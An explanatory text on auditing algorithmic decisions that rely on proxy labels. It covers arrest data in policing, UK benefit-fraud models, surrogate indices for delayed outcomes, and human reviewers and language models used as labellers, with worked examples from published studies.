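For most crimes, auditors have no equivalent of the health records. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites two exceptions. Researchers in Seattle used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. They found that concentrating police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people than for white people who did the same thing. Another team used the movement of mobile phones to measure speeding and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for how much people sped.

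Uneven policing can also mean that extra information makes a model worse. Suppose that in each of two areas, half of the residents have an 80% chance of committing an offence in a given year and the other half have a 20% chance. The areas differ only in how often an offence leads to an arrest. The table covers residents who were not arrested last year.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
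|---|---|---|
| Chance that an offence leads to arrest | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of an offence this year | 35% | 47% |
| Chance of an arrest this year | 32% | 14% |

A clean record is stronger evidence of good behaviour where the police catch most offenders. The residents of the heavily policed area are therefore less likely to offend, but they are more than twice as likely to be arrested. A model that predicts arrest will rank them as the riskier group if neighbourhood is one of its inputs. Without that input, it will give everyone in the table the same score, which is closer to the truth about offending.

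Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Adding an input to a model makes its predictions of the true outcome worse if, among people who are alike in all the other inputs, the new input is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. The proof assumes that the model's prediction is linear in the new input. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, adding an input does not make the predictions worse.

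To see how this might work with real records, they took 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Their simple model predicted re-arrest from age and number of earlier arrests, and their complex model also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The records contained real re-arrests but no measure of reoffending, so the researchers simulated it with this formula:

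P(reoffends) = logistic(−1 − age/100 + earlier arrests/2 + ρZ)

Z is 1 for a heavily policed area and 0 otherwise, and ρ sets how the area relates to offending among people with the same age and record. For a 30-year-old with two earlier arrests, the chance of reoffending is 43% outside a heavily policed area. Inside one, it is 31% if ρ is −0.5.

The simple model predicted reoffending better whenever ρ was negative, and the complex model did better once ρ was sufficiently positive. Because the researchers wrote the formula for reoffending themselves, the experiment shows what follows from each value of ρ but not which value is right, and arrest data cannot reveal that either. An auditor who compared the two models on re-arrest alone might therefore prefer the one that predicts reoffending less well.

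The researchers also tested the idea on the synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data, where a second measure was available. Both models predicted cost, but the simple one left out past costs and demographic facts, leaving 128 of the 150 inputs. The simple model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and enrolled more Black patients, at every programme size tested. This is better evidence than the crime simulation, because the researchers did not choose how the inputs related to the true outcome.

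When arrest is the only available label, an auditor can still work out how far the measured error rates might be from the true ones, as researchers have done for the COMPAS recidivism score.

### Incorrect claims and benefit fraud

Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish from a benefit claim. The National Audit Office's *Housing Benefit fraud and error* (2014) separates fraud, where claimants deliberately misrepresent their circumstances, from claimant error, where they unintentionally give wrong information. Officials can also cause incorrect payments through delays or mistaken assessments. According to Coston, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used any inaccuracy in a claim as its proxy for fraud, which mixed deliberate deception with honest mistakes.

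The department's documents show that its systems use different labels. Coston's description best fits the tool for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay rent. DWP's *A9/2020* (2020), a circular to local councils, explains that this tool predicts the probability that a claimant's circumstances have changed. Council staff then review the highest-risk claims.

In a pilot, 64% of the claims that the tool flagged as high risk were wrong. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that the figure fell to between 34% and 37% a year once the tool was in regular use. Even these lower figures overstate how well the tool finds fraud, because wrong claims include innocent mistakes. Mistakes are common, and the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that one of the department's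 review programmes found 20% of claims to be incorrect in 2024–25.

The label "incorrect" is close to ideal for deciding which payments to correct. In 2021–22, full reviews of flagged claims saved £2.71 for every pound spent. But the label can mislead when used to judge whether the tool unfairly casts suspicion on a group. People with irregular hours or changing households have more changes to report, and so more chances to make an honest mistake. Counting those mistakes as fraud would make heavy scrutiny of these people look justified.

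A second system assesses requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed universal credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, counts a referral by the model as correct if staff then refused the advance. The table shows each group's rate divided by the rate for its comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Rate of referral | Share of referrals counted as correct |
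|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department found "minimal concerns" of discrimination but decided to retrain the model, partly because of the results for older claimants and non-UK nationals. The nationality figures are more concerning than the near-equal shares of correct referrals suggest. If non-UK nationals are 2.27 times as likely to be referred and the referrals are equally accurate, they are also about 2.27 times as likely to be referred and then cleared.

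Staff are less likely to refuse an advance simply because the model flagged it, since they do not see the risk score or know that the model made the referral, and they also receive a random sample of low-risk requests. However, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record for the same system, states that the model's training target also comes from the outcomes of past advances. If staff have tended to refuse legitimate requests from some group, the model will learn to refer that group, and the audit will count the resulting refusals as correct.

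Both of the department's measures leave out the fraud that the model misses. The random sample, if it is large enough, would allow an estimate of that fraud for each group, based on the low-risk requests in it that staff refuse.

### Auditing against several proxies

These cases suggest a procedure for auditors who have to rely on recorded outcomes.

1. List the candidate proxies before looking at the policy's results.
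2. For each proxy, trace how a case comes to be recorded. Note who might drop out along the way, who might be included by mistake, and whether the policy's developers trained it on the same records.
3. Score the policy against each proxy separately and report every result.
4. Combine proxies only if they measure the same thing and go wrong for different reasons.

The third step matters because reasonable proxies can lead to opposite conclusions. In this invented example, each group contains 100 patients, and the policy offers 40 of them places in a support programme.

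| Proxy for need | Group | Positive cases | Positive cases offered a place | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cost | A | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| High cost | B | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Three or more chronic conditions | A | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Three or more chronic conditions | B | 60 | 30 | 50% |

Group A looks disadvantaged under the first proxy, and group B under the second. The policy passed over 30 people in group B who have three or more conditions. Only six of the people it passed over in that group had high costs, so the cost audit does not count at least 24 of the 30 as needy.

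Tracing how the records are produced can help an auditor decide which result to believe. Suppose people in group B find it harder to see a doctor. Both proxies will miss some of their illness, but cost will miss more, because a single visit can produce a diagnosis while high costs usually require repeated treatment. Ill people without a diagnosis are also unlikely to get a place under a policy that relies on medical records. Counting them among the ill would probably push group B's true positive rate below 50%, so the auditor has good reason to conclude that group B is the disadvantaged group.

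Combining proxies involves a trade-off. Suppose two proxies each have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for a positive label | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Either proxy is positive | 91% | 81% |
| Both proxies are positive | 49% | 99% |

If both proxies miss the same people, the first rule doesn't improve sensitivity, which stays at 70%. For example, adding convictions to arrests would identify hardly any offenders whom the police had missed. An auditor who uses a weighted index, like the one the healthcare manufacturer tried, should show the results for several sets of weights.

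An auditor can sometimes use more than one target. Coston proposes a test of whether a model predicts something it should not, such as race, and the test can use several acceptable proxies together.

### When the decision also changed the proxy

A proxy's error rates can depend on the decision a person received. For example, when cost was used as a proxy for need, its error rates differed between patients who were in a care programme and patients who were not. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues developed a method for this situation.

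Suppose the ideal label is high need without enrolment. Let Se₀ and Sp₀ be the sensitivity and specificity of cost among patients who were not enrolled. For unenrolled patients with recorded characteristics x:

P(high cost | x) = Se₀ × P(high need | x) + (1 − Sp₀) × [1 − P(high need | x)]

The first term covers patients whom cost correctly labels as high need, and the second covers those it labels as high need by mistake. Rearranging gives the quantity the auditor wants:

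P(high need | x) = [P(high cost | x) − (1 − Sp₀)] / (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1)

With the earlier estimates of 0.61 for sensitivity and 0.63 for specificity, a group in which 43% of patients have high costs would have an estimated high-need rate of 0.06/0.24 = 25%. If 44% had high costs, the estimate would be 29%. The correction magnifies any error in the cost data about fourfold because cost is such a weak proxy here. If sensitivity and specificity added up to 1, the proxy would contain no information about need and the formula would divide by zero.

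To train a model of need, the method works as follows.

1. Keep only the people who received the decision named in the label, here no enrolment.
2. Give more weight to those who were unlikely to receive that decision, so that the sample resembles the whole population.
3. Replace the usual penalty for a wrong prediction with a corrected one. If L₁ is the penalty when the patient has high need and L₀ the penalty when they do not, a patient with high costs contributes [Sp₀L₁ − (1 − Se₀)L₀] / (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1). A patient with low costs contributes [Se₀L₀ − (1 − Sp₀)L₁] / (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1).

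On average, these corrected penalties equal the ones the ideal labels would have given. An auditor can use the same formulas to estimate how often a policy is wrong by setting the penalty to 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The second step assumes conditional ignorability and overlap, as other adjustments for past decisions do.

The method needs a sensitivity and a specificity for each decision of interest. Estimating the effect of enrolment involves two decisions, enrolling and not enrolling, so it takes four error rates. If the proxy's reliability also differs between two groups, as the reliability of cost does between Black and white patients, it takes eight.

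When nobody has measured these rates, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues estimate them from what they call anchor assumptions. The rate of high cost equals Se among patients who certainly have high need, and 1 − Sp among patients who certainly do not. Other research may also supply the overall rate of high need. Any two of these three rates are enough to solve for both error rates.

The correction can fail badly if the anchor is wrong. The researchers tested the method on data from Oregon's 2008 health insurance lottery and from a job retraining programme. They treated the recorded outcomes as true and changed some of the labels, so they knew the real error rates. When given those rates, the method estimated the programmes' average effects about as well as a model trained on the unaltered labels. It did poorly when it had to assume that somebody was certain to have the outcome. That assumption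 did not appear to hold in the Oregon data, where the highest estimated risk of a new chronic condition was only about 85%.

Suppose a proxy is perfect and the highest true risk is 85%. An analyst who assumes that the riskiest people are certain to have the outcome will conclude that the proxy misses 15% of positive cases, and will raise everyone's estimated risk by about 18%. In the Oregon test, the method worked well when the researchers assumed instead that some people had no risk and used the known overall rate. They could tell which assumption was wrong only because they had the true outcomes, which an auditor working with a proxy lacks.

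## Using early outcomes when the real one arrives too late

Some ideal labels become available only after the audit is due. A lender that wants to know who defaults within three years has to wait three years, and a job programme meant to raise long-run earnings may have to wait longer. Until then, the auditor has only early outcomes, such as missed payments or first-year wages.

Early outcomes differ from surrogates such as arrests or medical bills because older records contain the outcome they stand in for. The auditor can therefore measure how early and late outcomes were related in past cases, then ask whether the same relationship holds in the cases under audit.

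### Prentice's condition

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out when an early outcome can replace a later one in judging a treatment. Once you know a person's early outcome, learning which treatment they received should tell you nothing more about the later one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write this as

W ⊥ Y | S, X

Here W is the treatment, Y the long-term outcome, S the early outcomes and X the facts recorded before treatment. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among people with the same".

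The condition fails if the treatment also affects the final outcome in ways that the early outcomes don't capture. Smaller classes, for example, may raise later earnings by improving social skills that test scores don't measure.

The surrogacy assumption can also fail when a hidden factor, such as employability, affects both the early and the later outcome. Suppose training helps people only by getting them a first job. Among people employed after six months, those without training found work unaided, so they may be more employable and stay in work longer. Training status then predicts later employment even among people with the same early outcome.

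A single early outcome rarely captures everything, so Athey and colleagues recommend combining several.

### The surrogate index

Suppose a lender randomly assigns new borrowers to one of two repayment policies, and an auditor wants to compare three-year default rates after only six months.

1. In older loans, fit a model that predicts default from the early outcomes and the recorded facts. Suppose 40% of borrowers who missed a payment in the first six months went on to default, compared with 5% of the others.
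2. Use the model to predict default for each new borrower. This prediction, E[Y | S, X], is the surrogate index.
3. Average the predictions under each policy and compare them. If 10% of borrowers miss an early payment under policy A and 6% under policy B, the predicted default rates are 8.5% and 7.1%.

The auditor can also use these predictions to estimate error rates. To estimate the true positive rate of a "high risk" flag, the auditor adds up the predicted probabilities among flagged borrowers and divides by the same sum for all borrowers. Rounding each prediction to a yes or no would be a mistake, because the highest predicted chance in this example is 40%, so nobody would be labeled a defaulter.

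The comparison of policies depends on three assumptions:

- Conditional ignorability holds (also called unconfoundedness). The lottery ensures this, because no unrecorded factor can influence who receives which policy.
- Prentice's condition holds (surrogacy). It would fail if policy B simply postponed large payments until the seventh month, since early missed payments would fall without any borrower becoming more able to repay.
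- People with the same early outcomes and recorded facts have the same chance of default in the old and new data (comparability). A recession could break this link.

Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions cannot be tested while the long-term outcome is missing from the new data, except by checking whether the groups overlap.

### Nine years of job-training data

Athey and colleagues tested the method against a known answer, using a randomised trial of GAIN, a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work in the 1980s. They tried to predict the programme's nine-year effect in Riverside County from early results there. They estimated the link between early and late outcomes from data on 13,725 people in three other counties.

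The actual effect was a 6.4 percentage point rise in the average quarterly employment rate. The naive estimate in the table assumes that the average effect so far will last for all nine years.

| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Riverside pushed people to take any job quickly, which produced large early gains that later faded. The naive estimate did not account for the fading, but six quarters of data were enough to bring the index close to the actual effect. The result for earnings was similar, with an index estimate of $239 per quarter against an actual effect of $249.

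This success depends partly on hindsight, because the researchers could tell that six quarters was enough only by comparing the estimates with the nine-year result. They suggest building a library of early outcomes that have worked in past trials, so that later studies can choose theirs in advance.

They also tested the assumptions on the full data. With six quarters of early outcomes, they found no sign that Prentice's condition failed. Comparability did fail, because people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early record and background.

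The estimate could still be accurate despite this because errors of the same size in the treated and untreated groups cancel when one group is subtracted from the other. They do not cancel in an audit that reports a default rate or compares groups whose errors differ. The six-quarter data were consistent with any effect from −7.6 to 19.4 points without the comparability assumption, and from −18.6 to 12.4 points without Prentice's condition.

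### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve every early signal and still make the real outcome worse, even when the signals and the outcome are strongly correlated, which is called the surrogate paradox. In an invented example, a news site tests daily alerts on two equally common types of subscriber.

| Subscriber | Visits in first month | Articles read in first month | Months subscribed |
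|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, no alerts | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Casual, alerts | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Keen, no alerts | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Keen, alerts | 22 | 33 | 22 |

Across the four rows, the correlation between visits and months subscribed is 0.98. Yet alerts shorten subscriptions by one month for casual readers and two for keen ones. An index would predict that alerts add about 2.3 months, because in older data from people without alerts, each extra visit goes with about 1.1 extra months. Keen readers visit often because they like the site, but the extra visits from alerts come from people who are getting annoyed.

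Adding the number of articles read as a second signal doesn't help, because alerts inflate both signals in the same way. A second signal is useful if the treatment can't raise it without also improving the real outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait advertisements, which attract clicks without creating interest in the product. Time spent on the seller's website would help identify them.

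### Judging a surrogate by the loss from acting on it

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, propose measuring how much worse decisions become when someone uses the surrogate to make them. Their surrogate regret is

R = E[Y(π_Y)] − E[Y(π_S)]

where π_Y is the rule that is best for the real outcome and π_S is the rule that is best for the surrogate. In the alerts example, π_S sends alerts to everyone and π_Y sends them to nobody. Average subscriptions are 13.5 months under the first rule and 15 under the second, so the regret is 1.5 months per subscriber.

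A limited budget can also cause problems. Suppose a different offer adds three months and three visits for each casual subscriber, and two months and four visits for each keen one. If the site can afford offers for everyone, the surrogate leads to the right decision. If it can afford them for only half of its subscribers, ranking people by the effect on visits sends every offer to keen subscribers. The average gain across all subscribers is then 1 month, compared with 1.5 for the best rule and 1.25 for choosing people at random.

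Xu and colleagues tested their measures on advertising records for 25.3 million users, with purchases as the real outcome. The two surrogates were whether the user visited the advertiser's website and whether the user was effectively exposed to the advertisement. Rules based on either surrogate beat random selection, with a regret of only 5 to 20 purchases per 100,000 users.

The researchers describe this loss as small, but few users bought anything, so the possible gain was small too. When the budget covered 5% of users, acting on a surrogate gave up 17% to 32% of the purchases that the best estimated rule would have added. When it covered 20% of users, the loss was 7% to 15%.

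An experiment at *The Boston Globe* gave more encouraging results. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), Yang, Eckles and colleagues studied about 45,000 digital subscribers, some of whom received a price cut from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. They used six months of revenue and reading habits to predict long-term revenue, then used those predictions to choose whom to target.

When the real outcomes arrived, this policy's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a policy trained on them, and better than that of one trained on short-term proxies. Yang and colleagues estimated that this and a second experiment raised revenue by $4–5 million over three years. But two policies can earn the same revenue while making different decisions about individuals, so their similar performance does not show that error rates would match across groups.

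### How the methods fail in simulations

By the time of most audits, some outcomes are already known. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, compares ways of using them in simulated experiments, mostly with 10,000 people. One method uses only data from people whose outcomes are known, and another is the surrogate index. A third, prediction-powered inference, uses the known outcomes to correct the predictions.

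The table shows how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true effect. A reliable method should score about 95%. Outcomes were available for 20% of people, or 10% in the subgroup row.

| What goes wrong | Known outcomes only | Surrogate index | Prediction-powered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| 20% of the effect bypasses the early signal | 96% | 68% | 96% |
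| 40% of the effect bypasses it | 96% | 2% | 96% |
| The signal predicts the outcome in only one subgroup | 94% | 41% | 94% |
| The link has changed since the older data | 95% | 31% | 95% |
| Later entrants differ from earlier ones | 79% | 95% | 94% |
| The effect grows over time | 68% | 0% | 57% |

When Prentice's condition held, the index reduced the typical error by about two-thirds compared with using known outcomes alone, while prediction-powered inference reduced it by about 30%. But a fairly small violation of the condition makes the index's intervals unreliable. The subgroup row matters most for a fairness audit, because a missed payment may be a stronger warning in one group than in another. An auditor who knows the groups can fit the model separately for each.

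In the last two rows, the known outcomes came from the people who entered the experiment first, as they usually do in practice. If the effect changes over time in a way that the recorded facts and early signals don't capture, no method can recover the later effect from the earliest cases.

These failures can be hard to notice. Chen also analysed a real email experiment with 64,000 customers, hiding most purchases and using website visits as the early signal. Among visitors, 6.4% of those who received an email bought something, compared with 5.4% of the others, so visits did not capture the email's whole effect. The index understated the effect on purchases by about 25%. A test for disagreement between the index and the prediction-powered estimate raised a warning in only 11% of trials.

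The ranking was very different when the task was choosing which policies to launch. Chen simulated companies that each ran 200 small experiments and launched a change if its estimated effect was positive and statistically significant. Relative regret is the share of the best possible gain that a company missed.

| Method | Relative regret |
|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 83.5% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 73.6% |
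| Surrogate index | 40.5% |
| Naive surrogate | 36.0% |

The naive surrogate multiplies the effect on the early signal by that signal's simple relationship with the real outcome. It did best despite its bias because a launch decision needs only an estimate with the right sign and enough precision to act on. Estimates from known outcomes alone were so noisy that companies missed most of the worthwhile changes. The simulation also did not penalise launching a useless change, which favours methods that lead companies to launch more often.

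The advantage depends on the surrogate showing the correct sign of the effect. When Chen made the surrogate point the wrong way in a tenth of the experiments, the index's regret rose to 54.9%, and its harmful launches rose from 0.23 to 3.16 per company. In another simulation, the treatment raised an early signal that harmed the outcome, but it improved the outcome more through a separate route. The true effect was 0.41, but the index estimated it at about −0.09 and got the sign wrong every time.

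Low regret in launch decisions is not enough to justify using a surrogate in an audit, because an auditor who has to report error rates needs accurate estimates of them.

### Monitoring a system before its labels mature

Fraud, credit and clinical systems keep making decisions while the outcomes of earlier decisions are still unknown. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for an outcome the blind period. It can last days or weeks for card fraud and years for some clinical predictions.

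While they wait for outcomes, organisations often check whether the system's inputs or scores have changed. Solozobov tested such checks on about 590,000 transactions with artificial changes added. The checks caught every change that altered the inputs, but missed changes in how often similar-looking transactions were fraudulent. Fraudsters who imitate ordinary customers cause this kind of change, and only outcomes can reveal it.

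The first labels to arrive can mislead as well. Suppose a payment system flags 100 of 200 fraudulent transactions, and staff phone the customers whose transactions it flagged. After two weeks, customers have confirmed 90 of the flagged frauds but only 45 of the others. An audit based on confirmed cases would report a true positive rate of 90/135 = 67%, when the real figure is 50%, because the calls lead customers to confirm flagged frauds sooner. If older records show that customers confirm 90% of flagged frauds and 45% of unflagged ones within two weeks, the auditor can divide each count by the matching confirmation rate and recover the true figure of 50%.

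### Re-scoring the audit

Once the real outcomes arrive, the auditor can replace the predictions with them and check the original conclusion. This works best if the auditor prepares for it during the first audit.

1. Save the policy's decisions, the early outcomes, the fitted model and its predictions. Write down which results would change the audit's conclusion.
2. Replace the predictions for a cohort only after its full outcome period has passed. Suppose 12% of borrowers in each of two groups will default within three years, but two thirds of the defaults in group A and one third in group B come in the first year. After one year, the groups' default rates would be 8% and 4%, a gap that will later disappear.
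3. Recalculate the same metrics for each group and publish them beside the original figures.
4. Compare predicted and actual outcomes separately for cases the policy flagged and cases it did not.
5. Refit the model and update the predictions for cohorts whose outcomes are still unknown.

The fourth step helps explain any error. Suppose a lender flagged 100 of 1,000 borrowers, and the index predicted 30 defaults among them and 45 among the rest, for an estimated true positive rate of 40%. If 45 borrowers in each group default, the actual rate is 50%, and all the error comes from the flagged borrowers. The flag evidently contained information about default that the index missed. If the predictions had been too low by a similar amount in both groups, it would be more likely that the link between early and late outcomes had changed.

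The first cohort to mature is also the oldest, so its results may not describe the policy's recent decisions. Waiting also produces no labels for the kind of applicants the lender refuses, unless it approved some of them at random at the start.

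## Using expert reviewers and language models as the source of labels

No later outcome will show whether a comment broke a platform's rules or whether an applicant met the stated requirements for a job. For decisions like these, an auditor can ask people to judge a sample of cases and use their answers as surrogate labels. Auditors now often ask language models as well.

### The labelling procedure

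Suppose a company uses software to screen applications for a supervisor's job, and an auditor wants to know whether it rejects qualified people.

1. Write the standard before anyone labels a case. "Enough experience" lets each reviewer choose a different threshold. "Has supervised at least three people for two years, paid or unpaid" is much harder to misread. A few practice cases will show where reviewers still interpret it differently.
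2. Draw a random sample from both the applications the software passed and those it rejected. Appeals and complaints are not representative of either.
3. Give reviewers the information that was available at the time of the decision and nothing later. A reviewer who knows how things turned out will tend to judge the decision by its result.
4. Hide the software's decision. A reviewer who sees a rejection may look for reasons to support it, which makes the software seem more accurate than it is.
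5. Hide the applicant's group where possible. Removing names may not be enough, because a school or a club can also reveal someone's background.
6. Have two or three reviewers judge each case without consulting one another.
7. Send the cases on which they disagree to an adjudicator, usually a more senior expert, along with a random sample of the cases on which they agree.
8. Keep every individual rating as well as the final label, so that the audit can show how far its results depend on disputed cases.

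Reviewers sometimes need to know a person's group, because medical criteria, for example, can differ by age and sex. The auditor can then prepare two versions of some cases that differ only in a detail such as race, and give each version to different reviewers. If the labels differ systematically between the two versions, the reviewers are biased.

### What agreement between reviewers shows

Auditors usually report agreement between two reviewers as Cohen's kappa:

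κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the reviewers would agree if each gave the same number of positive answers but assigned them to cases at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance.

High agreement shows that reviewers apply the same standard, which may not be the written one. In an invented example, two reviewers judge 100 applications for a supervisor's job. Both assume that unpaid experience does not count, although the written standard includes it.

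| Applications | Number | What the reviewers do |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, with paid experience | 30 | Both accept 28, and they split on 2 |
| Qualified, with only unpaid experience | 10 | Both reject all 10 |
| Not qualified | 60 | Both reject 58, and they split on 2 |

The reviewers agree on 96 of the 100 applications. If each accepts 30, chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, and kappa is 0.38/0.42 = 0.90, which most researchers would consider excellent. But both reviewers ignore unpaid experience, so even if an adjudicator settles all four split cases correctly, 10 of the 40 qualified applicants are still labeled unqualified. Suppose the qualified applicants include 20 from each of two groups, and eight of the ten mislabeled applicants are from group B. The labels are then wrong for 40% of the qualified people in group B and 10% in group A. If screening software also ignores unpaid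 experience, an audit using these labels would count its rejection of all ten as correct.

An adjudicator who sees only disagreements will never see these ten applications. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) avoids this problem by giving every reviewed case a known chance of adjudication, which can be lower when reviewers agree but never zero. If the adjudicator reviewed a random quarter of the 68 agreed rejections, the sample would probably include two or three of the ten mistakes, and each would represent about four mistakes. This works only if the adjudicator does not share the reviewers' assumption.

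A low kappa can be misleading too. If two reviewers each accepted only three of 100 applications, with one in common, they would agree on 96, but kappa would be just 0.31 because almost all of that agreement could arise by chance.

Agreement also cannot show whose judgement should be the standard. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* treated physicians' decisions about how urgently children needed care as the correct answers. By that measure, nurses were right about 53.1% of patients, with a kappa of 0.42, and ChatGPT 4o about 76.1%. If the nurses' decisions had been the standard, the physicians would have been right about 53.1% of patients. Auditors therefore have to choose the expert based on the definition of the ideal label.

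### Language models as labellers

To label a case with a language model, the auditor writes a prompt containing the standard, the case and the permitted answers, and a program turns the reply into a label. Researchers often call a model used this way a judge.

The main attraction of using language models as labellers is their low cost. In a hiring audit, the technology firm re-cinq estimated that labelling would cost about $8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, $31 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $294 with Claude Opus. It chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because it was concerned that cheaper models would miss subtle bias.

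A model is more consistent than a tired reviewer, and with suitable settings it will usually give the same answer to the same prompt. But this consistency can make its mistakes harder to notice. Three runs of the same model will often repeat the same error, whereas a majority vote of three people can cancel some errors because they may misread a standard in different ways.

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a language model's answers. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave five models the same description of an asthma attack, 25 times in each of two formats. When the models had to pick one of four lettered options, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of the 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time when they could answer in their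 own words. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. The study tested medical advice rather than labelling, but an auditor writing a labelling prompt faces the same choice of format.

A language model used as a judge may also make the same errors as the policy under audit, especially if that policy uses the same model or a closely related one. The judge would then mark some of the policy's mistakes as correct. This was another reason for re-cinq's choice, since Claude Opus was one of the models it was auditing. Using a different company's model reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because companies train their models on similar text.

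### LLM hacking

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often researchers would reach a wrong conclusion by using model labels in place of human ones. They define "LLM hacking" as any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it.

The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science research, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models labelled the texts, using five to seven prompts per task, and produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and again with each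 set of model labels. A fairness audit makes the same kind of comparison between groups of people.

The table shows the results for the best and worst models. The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, as determined by the human labels.

| Conclusion from the model's labels | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where there was none | 26% | 26% |
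| Missed a real difference | 32% | 59% |
| Found a real difference, but in the wrong direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

Someone who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. Even with only the seven best models, someone could invent a difference in 70% of cases and hide one in 68%. This matters for audits because the company being audited may choose the model.

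On one task, some labels scored 93% on F1, a common measure of accuracy, but still led to the wrong conclusion about half the time. A few errors can create or hide a difference between groups if they fall mostly on one group. Agreement between the human labellers did not correlate with the risk of a wrong conclusion.

Some of these wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound. The study counts a result as wrong if it moves from just below the usual threshold for statistical significance to just above it, even when the estimated difference barely changes. Errors were most common near that threshold. The models are also much less capable than those available in late 2026. But the researchers removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, and an auditor cannot leave out difficult cases.

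Baumann and colleagues also tested precautions:

- Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. Moving from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to one with 70 billion reduced the risk from 37% to 32%.
- Adding examples or more detailed instructions to the prompt made little difference on average. Rewording a prompt could still change an individual result, but no style of prompt was reliably safe.
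- Using only 100 human labels, and no model labels, kept the rate of false differences to about 10%. Mixing human and model labels without a correction gave 30% to 40%. The drawback is that a small sample misses many real differences, and even 1,000 human labels left an overall risk of about 20%.
- Statistical corrections that use human labels to adjust for the model's errors brought false differences down to the expected rate, but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

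They also recommend choosing the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them. This prevents an auditor from reporting only the convenient results and lets readers see whether the conclusion holds when the prompt changes.

### When several labels are defensible

Reviewers may disagree because a case has more than one reasonable answer, which researchers call rating indeterminacy. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes. A task is ambiguous if it gives too little context to work out what a speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". More context may resolve ambiguity and a better definition may resolve vagueness, but some cases will still have more than one reasonable answer.

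Forcing reviewers to give one label when both labels seem reasonable can lead an auditor to choose the wrong model as a judge. Suppose reviewers and two models label 100 comments as toxic or not toxic, and the reviewers choose "not toxic" whenever both labels seem reasonable.

| Comments | Number | Reviewers' forced answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly toxic | 20 | Toxic | Toxic for 10, not toxic for 10 | Toxic |
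| Either answer is defensible | 30 | Not toxic | Not toxic | Toxic |
| Clearly acceptable | 50 | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |

Judge 1 agrees with the reviewers on 90 comments and judge 2 on only 70, so the usual test would select judge 1. But judge 1 misses half of the clearly toxic comments, while judge 2 never gives an answer the reviewers would consider unreasonable. Judge 1 scores higher because it resolves doubtful cases in the same direction as the reviewers, which outweighs its mistakes on the clear ones.

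In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose asking reviewers for a response set, meaning every answer they consider reasonable, instead of forcing them to choose one. They prove that forced choices alone cannot reveal these sets, even if reviewers never make a mistake. For example, a forced label of "not toxic" does not show whether the reviewer found the comment harmless or borderline.

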